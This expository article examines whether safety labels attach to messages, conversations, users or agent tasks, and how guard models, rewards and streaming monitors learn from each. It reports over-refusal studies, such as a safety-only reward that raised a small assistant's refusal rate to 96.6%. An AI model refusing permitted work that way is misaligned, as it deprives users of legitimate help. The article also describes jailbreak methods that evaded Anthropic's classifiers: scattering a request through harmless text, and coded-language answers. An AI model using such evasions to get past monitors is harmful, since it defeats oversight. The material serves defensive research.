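# The unit of a safety label: message, conversation, user or task, and what models learn from each

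## What a safety label is attached to

Companies that run language models and researchers who study them collect records of what people type and how the models reply. Human raters or other models then label pieces of those records as safe or unsafe. These safety labels help train chatbots and the filters around them, and they inform decisions about which accounts to close. The unit of a label is the stretch of interaction it covers, which might be one message, a whole conversation or everything one person did in a month. Datasets differ in the unit they use, often without much comment.

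A safety label can only record harm that falls entirely within the unit it covers, such as a message or a conversation. The unit also determines which content is blamed for the harm. If a ten-reply conversation contains one bad reply and the whole conversation is labeled "unsafe", a model that learns from that label has no direct way to tell the bad reply from the other nine.

### Four units in use

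The smallest common unit is the message, which is either a user's prompt or a model's response. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented Meta's first guard model, a classifier that judges whether a prompt, response or conversation is safe. Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe the company's own systems for faults) labeled 13,997 prompts and, separately, the response to each. They found 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses unsafe, so at least 678 safe prompts received unsafe responses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses message labels for everyday moderation. Its automated tools screen prompts, responses and uploads, and the usual consequence, according to its help page, is a warning or a blocked reply.

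A conversation label covers a whole dialogue. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, one model plays a user who presses for a forbidden behavior. A judge model then gives the finished dialogue one verdict, and lists the offending turns if the verdict is unsafe. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examines a gaming platform's running chat, which isn't already divided into conversations. A line in that chat can be friendly or part of grooming depending on the lines around it. The study divides the chat into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, a length chosen partly to keep the inputs manageable for models and human reviewers. A different block length would have changed what counted as a conversation, and presumably some of the labels.

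The units above the conversation are the session (one sitting, or one run of activity) and the user, usually represented by an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who assess a flagged account or conversation together with patterns of behavior over time. They can ban the user, and the company notifies the police if a threat is imminent and credible. Past violations also affect the penalty, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, so a verdict on an account depends partly on earlier verdicts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Over the same months it received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000. Some of the bans were for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, so not all of them are safety verdicts.

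The fourth unit is the task. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, and its trajectory is the full record of its run, including messages, tool calls and tool results. *AgentDoG* (2026) counts a trajectory as safe if the agent executes no unsafe action, even when someone gave it malicious instructions. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) applies the same standard to 2,075 trajectories from AgentDojo, a test environment in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted task, which it did in 369 runs. If the agent read the planted instruction but ignored it, the trajectory is safe even though it contains hostile text, so a classifier that looks for hostile text would mislabel it.

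### Judged span and visible context

People often use "granularity" to describe both the judged span and the visible context of a safety label. The judged span is the part of the record on which the labeler gives a verdict. The visible context is the larger part that the labeler may read while judging. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues showed raters an entire conversation and asked them to assess its highlighted last turn. The parents who labeled data for *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, read a prompt and a response but were told to evaluate only the response. The raters in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had to listen to every turn of a spoken dialogue before choosing one label for it. All three sets of labels could be called "conversation data", but only those in *LALM-as-a-Judge* apply to a whole conversation.

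Even when the labeled span stays the same, the instructions can change how the labeler uses the context. The standard instruction for Llama Guard 3, as reproduced in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), supplies a conversation and requests an assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" message. *TRACE* (2026) rewrites the instruction so that the same model still judges the last message, but counts one that looks benign on its own as unsafe if the conversation is steering toward harm. Anthropic made a comparable change when it replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that judges outputs in the context of their inputs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half and raised computing costs by 50%.

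A labeler might see only the prefix, meaning the record up to the point being judged, or might read the whole record and judge with hindsight. *DailySafe* (2026) judges each response against the information available at the time, so later evidence does not make an earlier response unsafe, and a later correction does not excuse earlier bad guidance. That seems the right rule for grading an assistant, which had only the prefix to go on. It would be an odd rule for investigating a user, which depends mostly on hindsight.

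### How a label reaches a model

A label can influence a model in three ways, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) uses all three.

One use of safety labels is to train a guard model. Developers collect text, get a label for each piece, and train a classifier to predict the label from the text. The Qwen Team trained a guard on more than 1.19 million samples, some labeled by people and many by a vote among several Qwen models. The guard classifies a user's latest query or the assistant's response, with the earlier dialogue as context, because its training examples were structured that way.

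Developers can also use the label to train the assistant itself. A rater or a model may compare two answers, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Alternatively, each answer receives a numerical reward. The Qwen Team gave a small assistant, Qwen3-4B, a reward of 1 whenever the guard found both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In the assistant's non-reasoning mode, the share of answers that a separate judge model scored as safe rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, while the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of those refusals were of harmful prompts, since the test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. But a safety label on one response doesn't show whether a refusal was unnecessary, and nothing in this reward discouraged refusing everything. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, the refusal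 rate fell to 5.3% and the safety rate was 86.5%.

The remaining route leads to a monitor, which follows an interaction as it unfolds and can flag or stop it. The Qwen Team built a version of its guard that gives a verdict on every token (a word or word fragment) as the assistant produces it. Few token labels existed, so the team derived them from response labels. It had several models continue each unsafe response from every point in the text. It then marked the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or borderline and a judge model, given only the text so far, also classified that text as unsafe. Deriving labels for one unit from labels made for another is called label conversion.

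Monitors can also work at the level of the user. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that Anthropic runs on Claude's use of computers. A model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from one user, and assigns a harm class that determines whether a person reviews the case.

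### The numbers used to grade a classifier

Most classifiers produce a score before a verdict. Llama Guard's answer begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" as that first word serves as the score. Whoever deploys the classifier picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

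AUC is a way to grade the scores without picking a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

These three numbers don't depend on how common harm is, so it is easy to read too much into them. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common harm is, which in turn depends on the unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% for both messages and users. Among a million messages, it catches 90 of the 100 real cases and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.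 Among a million users, it catches 630 of 700 real cases and raises 9,993 false alarms, so about six flags in a hundred are correct. Deployed systems therefore aim for far lower false-positive rates. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic.

### One case at every unit

Suppose someone asks an assistant on Monday how late a certain kind of office usually stays open, and whether a colleague on the early shift would be out by four. On Wednesday, in a new conversation, the same person asks which way the colleague would probably walk to the station, and which cafés on that route serve coffee in the late afternoon, since she likes to stop for one. The assistant answers all of these questions. On Friday, the person opens a third conversation by writing that the colleague has told them to stay away and that they intend to follow her home unnoticed,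 and asks where to wait. The assistant refuses, and the conversation ends after that one exchange.

| What the label covers | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt on Monday and Wednesday | Safe | People ask such things to arrange lifts and meetings |
| Each reply on Monday and Wednesday | Safe | Ordinary help, given what the assistant had to go on |
| Friday's prompt | Unsafe | It states the intent |
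| Friday's reply | Safe | It is a refusal |
| Monday's and Wednesday's conversations | Safe | Neither contains a sign of harm |
| Friday's conversation | Depends on the rule | Unsafe if the label covers the user's conduct, safe if it covers only the assistant's |
| The user | Unsafe | Friday's message explains the earlier questions |
| The task and its outcome | No label possible | No agent acted, and the record does not show what happened on the street |

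Every reply from the assistant is labeled safe, and so is every conversation under the *CompanionSafe* rule, which counts a dialogue as safe when the assistant declines. But by Friday the user already had the hours, the route and the coffee stop, so the refusal withheld rather little. The label on the user conflicts with all the labels on the assistant's conduct, though none of them is a mistake.

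On Wednesday evening, nobody could responsibly have labeled this user unsafe, because a friend planning a birthday surprise might have sent the same questions. If the person had come back on Friday under a second account, the user label might never have become available.

If the order is reversed, with the threat on Monday and the question about the route on Friday, the later conversation looks benign to a system that lacks the earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses this problem with short factual notes that carry information about serious risks from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's internal tests of harm-to-others cases across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52%. Such notes would let the assistant refuse the route question in the reversed story, but they could not have helped it on Monday or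 Wednesday in the original, because there was nothing yet to note.

### When one label follows from others

The case raises a question that applies to every unit. When is the label at one unit a function of the labels at a smaller unit, and what is lost when it is not? The larger label is a function of the smaller ones, in the mathematical sense, if any two records with the same smaller labels must also have the same larger label.

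Sometimes it is one by construction. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) a judge model assesses every turn along with its prefix, and the conversation is unsafe if any turn is. Write 1 for an unsafe turn and 0 for a safe one, and the conversation's label is

$$Y = \max(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

If this rule is extended to all of the stalker's prompts, each judged alone, it labels the user correctly, but only because the user confessed in Friday's message. Without that message, the rule would label the same person "safe", even though the plan is the same.

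Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. That user might be testing an interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The two users need different labels, but both can produce the same list of harmless-looking interactions, each labeled safe. No formula can therefore determine the user's label from the interaction labels alone, including the usual practice of adding up flagged messages into a violation rate. Labeling the user from summaries of the interactions can help, because a summary keeps some of the content that a score discards, such as what was clicked and how often.

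The same problem arises when a label for a whole dialogue or trajectory is applied to its parts. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) had people label whole dialogues, then needed separate labels for prompts and responses. It gave each prompt the label of its dialogue. Responses in safe dialogues were also labeled safe, but a response in an unsafe dialogue might have been a refusal, so a jury of three language models labeled those. *DreamGuard* (2026) went back through unsafe agent trajectories to find the first hazardous step. Where the record did not support a reliable answer, it kept only the trajectory's label and left the case out of its timing measurements.

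*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most agent-safety datasets give one verdict per trajectory, which doesn't identify the step that called for intervention or the earlier evidence that would have justified it. The missing step is a serious gap for anyone who wants to stop an agent before it does damage.

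## Labels on single messages and responses

A label on a single message identifies exactly which text is at fault. A service can then withhold that reply or decline that prompt without removing the rest of the conversation. Raters can also label single messages quickly, because the texts are short and require little other context.

Labels on single messages and responses work best for text that is harmful in itself. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) call this utterance-level unsafety in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, and their example is a speaker who wants to punch women in the face. An earlier message is unlikely to make that statement acceptable.

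A model trained on message labels can use any feature of the text that predicts them, and topic and vocabulary are usually the easiest. Sun and colleagues encountered this problem with DiaSafety, their dataset of replies that look harmless alone but may be unsafe as answers to the message before them. They trained two classifiers on it. Detoxify had previously learned to recognize toxic comments one at a time, while the other classifier started from a general language model without that training. Detoxify reached an F1 of 79.9 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 100), and the other classifier reached 85.7. The second classifier also divided the work among five specialized models, which may explain part of the difference, but Detoxify's earlier training on single comments evidently gave it no advantage.

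### Separate labels for the request and the response

A prompt and its response need separate labels because a harmful prompt can get a harmless response. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) describes a prompt that asks how to write an article about executing a mass shooting. GPT-4 refused in one sentence. Raters gave the prompt the highest severity for violence and the response a zero. An assistant trained on this pair would learn to avoid the refusal if both were labeled "unsafe", and a filter for incoming requests would learn to let the prompt through if both were labeled "safe". AEGIS2.0 relabeled the responses in unsafe dialogues for much the same reason.

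Hu and colleagues at Microsoft studied how severity changes between a prompt and its response. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts to cover four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity, from 0 for safe to 3 for high. The researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off. Annotators then labeled prompts and responses independently on the same scale.

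The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. The middle figure sounds worse than it is, since most of those pairs are safe prompts with safe answers. Counting every severity above zero as harmful gives a clearer picture:

| | Safe response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt | 364 | 32 |
| Harmful prompt | 745 | 109 |

Copying each prompt's label onto its response would mislabel 777 of the 1,250 responses, or 62%. The share would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because the annotators deliberately made two-thirds of these prompts harmful.

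Based on the table, a service that reviewed responses only after harmful prompts would review 854 responses and find 109 harmful ones, a precision of 13%. It would miss the 32 harmful responses that followed safe prompts, for a recall of 77%. But 29 of those 32 had the lowest harmful severity, and all seven of the most severe responses followed harmful prompts. Prompt screening therefore did better on the worst cases than its overall recall suggests, though seven is a small sample.

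Some of the 40 responses that scored higher than their prompts are also debatable. One prompt stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument of early modern Europe. The model confirmed this and described how the device crushed fingers, as a museum caption might, which raised the violence score from 0 to 2. Another prompt, about the user's interest in bondage, scored 2 for sexual content. The model gave detailed advice on avoiding injury, and its response scored 3 because the scale measures how explicit and practical a text is. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem in a second test, where six models answered the same 600 public prompts and GPT-5 did the labeling. Between 3.5% and 9.7% of responses rose in severity, depending on the model, but some of those were faithful historical or educational answers.

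Responses were much harder to grade than prompts. With a written rubric, GPT-5 found 92% of the harm labels on prompts but only 48% of those on responses, and its precision fell from 82% to 23%. Harm was rarer among the responses, which would lower precision but doesn't explain the fall in recall. Of 329 errors on responses, 233 were false alarms. Two language models sorted the errors by cause, with a third to settle disagreements, and traced 47% to educational or explanatory framing and 43% to individual words that triggered a wrong grade. GPT-5 had not trained on these labels, so small classifiers with narrow training data are not the only models that react to wording.

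### Training on the output instead of the request

For years, developers trained assistants to either answer a request or refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this went wrong with OpenAI's o3. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opened by asking how to light the material. Since both answers would have contained the same information, at least one decision was wrong. Refusal training had taught the model to look for signs of bad intent in the prompt, and the engineering-style prompt had few.

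OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is to judge what the assistant produces. Training has two main stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers that reason through a written safety policy and then take one of three forms. The assistant may answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the response's safety $s$ from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

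$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Some invented scores illustrate this. A complete set of dangerous instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The assistant therefore learns to give the most useful answer that is still safe. A reward for safety alone, such as the one that led the Qwen Team's small assistant to refuse nearly everything, would be the same for the refusal and the general explanation.

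The request still matters. Both reward models read the prompt along with the final response, so in the previous section's terms, the response is the judged span and the prompt is visible context. The policy's criterion used to be whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. But if a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the assistant should refuse to provide even general information that it would give to other people.

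To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one with refusal training, and gave them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new model's answers were safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The two models were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, though the new one did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

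The gain was larger under an automated grader, with helpfulness on malicious prompts rising by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale gives bare refusals the lowest score and gives more to refusals with safety advice or alternatives. The new training rewards these fuller refusals, so part of the gain comes from how the scale is defined. The severity results seem more informative. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in much besides safety training.

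Some later work also aims for better responses but still separates answering from refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, doesn't change when a model refuses, but tries to make the refusal more explanatory and constructive. All these methods reward or adjust one response at a time, so they don't address a harmful task split across several answers that are each acceptable.

### How often context changes the verdict

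If labelers need to see the prompt to judge a response, they may need earlier messages too. An early study suggested that this is rare. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw each comment alone, and another group also saw the preceding comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups' labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the context labeled nine of these toxic and four harmless. The researchers also trained a range of classifiers on a larger set of comments and found no evidence that including the previous comment in the input improved them.

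The 5.2% is a share of all comments, most of which were harmless with or without context. Workers without context labeled 11 comments toxic and workers with context labeled 16, so of the 20 comments that either group labeled toxic, the groups agreed on only seven and disagreed on 13. Context may not explain all of the disagreement, since each group supplied only three ratings per comment and no second group repeated the task under the same conditions. But in the larger set, with 10,000 comments per condition, the toxic share also rose with context, from 0.6% to 1.5%.

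There are better reasons not to apply the result to assistants. "Toxic" in this study meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and rudeness mostly shows in the words themselves. An assistant can do harm politely, by agreeing with something or by giving bad advice. Its messages are also nearly always answers, and the meaning of a reply such as "yes, that should be enough" depends on the question. Unlike some users of assistants, Wikipedia's editors had no reason to arrange a conversation so that a harmful reply would look innocent. The workers also saw only one earlier comment, because in trials with more they tended to ignore the context.

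DiaSafety, from the following year, comes closer to a chatbot's situation. Sun and colleagues collected pairs of messages, mostly from Reddit, with some from existing datasets and some with chatbot replies. Raters first saw each reply alone, and the researchers discarded any that was unsafe by itself. The remaining replies were then labeled again in the context of the preceding message. People labeled three of the five categories at this stage, and the researchers relied largely on classifiers for the other two. The dataset has about 11,500 pairs, of which 5,181 are unsafe. A typical unsafe reply is "I think so," which is harmless alone but unsafe in answer to a racist generalization.

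Message-level tools did badly on such replies. Given only the reply, Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detection service, had an F1 of 11.5 for unsafe cases, compared with 48.1 for random guessing. The researchers' own classifier, which also identified the category of harm, had an overall F1 of 84.0 with context and 70.6 without it.

This 13-point gap comes from data the researchers selected because context decides the label, so it doesn't show how often such replies occur in real use. The score without context is perhaps more surprising, because raters had found every one of those replies harmless on its own. In the category for unqualified medical advice, the classifier scored 90.9 without context and 94.5 with it. Sun and colleagues suggest that words for medicines and recommendations revealed the label. A classifier can therefore do well on a context-sensitive dataset partly by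 learning its topics.

DICES raters judged only the last turn of conversations that ran to as many as five turns. But Aroyo and colleagues worded several questions as if they were about the whole conversation, such as whether it contained harmful content or unfair bias. If a chatbot made a biased remark in its first reply and apologized in its last, a careful rater could reasonably answer yes or no to the question about bias. The dataset has 104 usable ratings for each of 350 conversations, which makes it valuable for studying disagreement between raters. But nobody rated the last turns without seeing the earlier ones, so researchers cannot use DICES to measure how much the earlier turns changed the ratings.

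### Judging a response with its conversation

Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules, provide the clearest practical test of context. Testers got past the company's old prompt classifier by scattering a request through a longer, harmless text. They got past the separate response classifier by having the model answer in coded language, which looks innocent without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange classifier that replaced both. It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the response together with the prompt as the model writes. The developers did not need special training data because their existing prompt classifier worked well in the new role.

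Anthropic measured the gain by inviting people to attack both systems. Each attacker tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five. Anthropic reports that the rate of these vulnerabilities fell by more than half, based on 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one.

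The counts behind that claim are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, but two or fewer would have occurred by chance about one time in five. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Two other measurements also favor the exchange classifier. The one attack that worked against it on all eight questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for four such attacks on the old system. The exchange classifier also refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the old pair. Context apparently helped it recognize harmless exchanges as well as harmful ones.

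Computation rose by 50% because a larger model had to read every response. Anthropic far more than offset that increase by adding a first check that takes little computation. The check is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the two scores together decide those cases. Anthropic reports that this system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the old pair of classifiers, or roughly 1% of the computing power used to run the assistant. In 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability.

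### Labels on words and tokens

A classifier that runs during generation must classify a response before it is complete, but a label on the whole response doesn't show when the classification should happen. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried to provide that information with FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label on every token.

To decide which words were harmful, they first compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it gave to each word. Then they asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. Neither method gave sensible labels when they checked the results by hand. In the end they had a model label each sentence, then marked the content words (chiefly nouns, verbs and adjectives) in every harmful sentence as harmful and all other words as benign. By this rule, 33% of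 the words in a typical harmful response to a harmful prompt are harmful.

The streaming monitor that learned from these labels scores each token in light of the prompt and the text so far, and it stops the response once the number of harmful tokens reaches a limit, $k$. A higher limit means fewer false alarms and more misses. As $k$ went from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. During training, the monitor also learned to judge the complete response, and a further term tied the two judgments together:

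$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \cdot c_{\text{tok}}\right).$$

Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the estimated probability that the whole response is harmful, and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest such probability for any single token. The penalty is large when the response looks harmful but none of its tokens does. When a token looks harmful in a response that seems benign, the penalty is zero, and only the token labels correct the mistake.

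On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens, and it caught over 80% of these responses within the first 30% of tokens. Its largest version had an F1 of 97.5, averaged over harmful and benign responses, while a classifier of the same size trained on whole responses scored 92.8 when it read them to the end. At two smaller sizes, the monitor came within 0.3 points of whole-response detection. When the largest whole-response classifier had to judge responses as they grew, its score dropped to 78.6 and it stopped more than a third of the benign ones. A classifier that judges one unit well can evidently judge a smaller one poorly, even on the same text.

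FineHarm may make early detection look easier than it is. Of its 12,837 harmful responses, all but 160 answer harmful prompts, and the monitor sees the prompt. After such a prompt, much of the remaining task is to tell compliance from refusal, which is often clear from the first few words. A harder test would use responses that turn harmful halfway through answering an innocent question. Li and colleagues also ran existing moderation tools on complete responses. Llama Guard 3 found 83% of the harmful ones, though it had not been trained on FineHarm.

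The meaning of the token labels is also unclear. Suppose a set of dangerous instructions tells the reader to stir the mixture and wait ten minutes. If the labeling model judges that sentence harmful, "stir", "wait" and "minutes" all become harmful tokens. The same words would be benign in a soup recipe, so their labels really describe the sentence. Li and colleagues report that their monitor stops mainly at nouns and verbs, which they take as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. But the labels had excluded most other kinds of word from the start, so the monitor was almost bound to stop mainly at nouns and verbs. In one of their examples, the text turns from a warning about poaching to a guide for poachers at the word "However", which would count as benign because it is a function word.

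When the harm lies in a whole passage, it makes more sense to read a token's score as a judgment of the text up to that point. Anthropic's probe works this way. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on exchanges that each had a single harmfulness score and no token labels, yet the probe had to make a prediction at every token. Ordinary training would apply the exchange's final label to every token in it. If two exchanges shared a harmless opening and only one later became harmful, the same opening would be labeled harmful once and harmless once, and the probe would learn to give it a 0.5 probability of harm, even though the opening is harmless in both.

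Their solution was to give the tokens unequal weight. The probe's raw score is first averaged over the last 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes. If $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, the weight of that token in training is

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens at which the probe sees no harm get almost no weight, so it can call the opening harmless at little cost, even in an exchange that ends badly. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, which is appropriate for a system in which one alarm blocks everything that follows. Successful attacks were least common when the developers used both the averaging and the weighting, and most common when they used neither.

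With this method, nobody has to mark the point where an exchange becomes harmful. The probe identifies a point itself, but the tests did not measure whether it was the right one. They counted an attack as blocked if the classifier raised an alarm at any time during the response, even after most of the harmful content had appeared.

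## Labels on whole conversations

A label on a whole conversation can record harm that takes several messages to develop. One user may ask each time for slightly more than the assistant gave before. Another may wait until the last message to explain what the earlier questions were for. Dependence on a chatbot can build up over months of affectionate replies, none of which a rater would mark as unsafe.

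*CompanionSafe* reports that, averaged over ten companion models, 9.8% of one-turn dialogues were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn dialogues. In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, the companion's first reply was acceptable, so a test of first replies would have missed the problem. OpenAI has also found that safe behavior is harder to maintain in long conversations.

But a longer dialogue gives a model more chances to fail, so these figures don't show that the risk grows with each turn. The benchmark's data on when failures began allow a rough estimate of the risk at each turn. About 5% of the seven-turn dialogues failed at the first turn. Of those still safe, about 6% failed at each of the second and third turns, 5% at each of the fourth and fifth, and 3% at each of the last two. These estimates show no steady rise in risk, though the late decline may only mean that the weakest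 models had already failed.

Extra context can even make a model safer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoSafe*, turned single harmful prompts into three-turn dialogues that end with the harmful question. That question refers to an earlier turn, using a phrase such as "a person with this condition" instead of naming the illness. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the single prompts and 39.4% of the dialogues. Llama 3's rate fell from 34.9% to 11%, partly because it refused more often and because the earlier turns gave models more information about what the user wanted.

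A conversation label doesn't show which turn was harmful, or whether the user or the assistant was responsible. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) gives each conversation one label, 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for a safe conversation. Its detector can score the risk at every turn and raise an alert once the score passes a threshold, and earlier alerts count as better. With only one label, nobody can check whether an alert was justified when it came. A detector that raises an alert at a harmless opening is rewarded for speed if the conversation later becomes a jailbreak, and is penalized only if it also raises alerts in safe conversations.

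### Recovering message labels

Multiple-instance learning is the standard method for learning about individual examples from labels on groups of them. Researchers developed it in the 1990s to predict which molecules would work as drugs. A molecule can take many shapes, and a laboratory test shows whether the molecule works but not which shape is responsible. Treating every shape of a working molecule as a working shape produced many false positives. Marking every message in an unsafe conversation as unsafe produces false positives in the same way.

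The usual assumption is that a group is positive exactly when at least one of its members is. For conversations, this is the earlier maximum rule applied to messages judged alone. Under this rule, safe conversations are more informative than unsafe ones. A safe conversation of 20 messages yields 20 safe labels, while an unsafe one shows only that at least one message is unsafe.

If a conversation is unsafe exactly when at least one of its messages is unsafe, a learner can work out some message labels by comparing conversations. Suppose one conversation contains messages of types A and B and is safe, and another contains types B and C and is unsafe. Then B must be safe, so C must be unsafe. But if C and D always appear together, perhaps because a harmful answer always follows the same role-play setup, the learner can't tell from the conversation labels whether C, D or both are unsafe.

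When the harm lies in a combination of messages, no set of labels on single messages fits all the conversations, however much data there is. In an example from *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), someone asks "Should I hurt myself?" and gets the reply "Yes, you should definitely do it!" The question is a plea for help, and the reply would be fine after a question about applying for a job. Since both messages can appear in safe conversations, both must have the label 0 under the rule, and their combination then gets a 0 too, even though it is harmful.

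One solution, used in *Beyond Binary Labels*, is to judge each message together with the messages before it. The reply is then unsafe because it follows that question, and the rule works again. This method shows where the harm appeared but not which earlier messages made it possible. It also assumes that the conversation became unsafe at a particular message, which may not be true when dependence grows slowly.

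Other versions of multiple-instance learning drop the assumption that one harmful message makes a conversation harmful. In one version, a conversation is harmful only if it contains several required kinds of message, which fits requests that look harmless separately but are dangerous together. Another requires a minimum number of such messages, which fits emotional dependence, where hundreds of affectionate replies may matter much more than one. A model trained under these assumptions might learn which messages contribute to the harm, but a filter that blocked all of them would mostly block messages that are harmless on their own.

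### Adding up message flags

Going from message labels to a conversation label looks easier, since a service can simply apply the maximum rule to its guard's flags. The trouble is that the guard's errors accumulate. If the guard wrongly flags each harmless message with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations of $n$ messages that it wrongly flags is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

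If a guard has a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one message in a harmless 200-message conversation is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. For ten messages, the chance is about 1%. To keep it at 1% for 200 messages, the guard could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 20,000.

Real errors are not independent. A novelist working on a crime story may trigger the same false alarm dozens of times, all in one conversation. The guard wrongly flags 20% of harmless 200-message conversations if no conversation contains more than one error, but only 0.1% if the errors are as concentrated as possible. The 18% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case.

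The rule is still harder on people who have long conversations. A service could require two flags instead of one, which would reduce the 18% to about 1.7% if errors were independent. But the service would then ignore a conversation with only one harmful reply, even if that reply was clearly harmful.

### Refusals that inherited "unsafe"

NVIDIA's AEGIS2.0 dataset shows how developers can mislabel a response by copying the conversation's label onto it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 16,880 prompts without responses and 17,368 prompt-response pairs, so even the "dialogues" were very short. Twelve annotators labeled the data, with at least three judgments per item. Each pair had only one label, so copying it onto the response would have marked a polite refusal of an unsafe request as "unsafe".

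The jury of three language models prevented this by relabeling such responses with a majority vote. To measure how much the jury's labels helped, Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of a guard based on Llama 3.1 8B, one with those labels and one in which every response had its dialogue's label. The scores below are F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs.

| Test set | What the guard judges | Separate response labels | Dialogue labels only |
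|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Responses | 0.753 | 0.511 |
| XSTest | Responses | 0.789 | 0.521 |
| WildGuardTest | Prompts | 0.816 | 0.787 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts | 0.789 | 0.793 |

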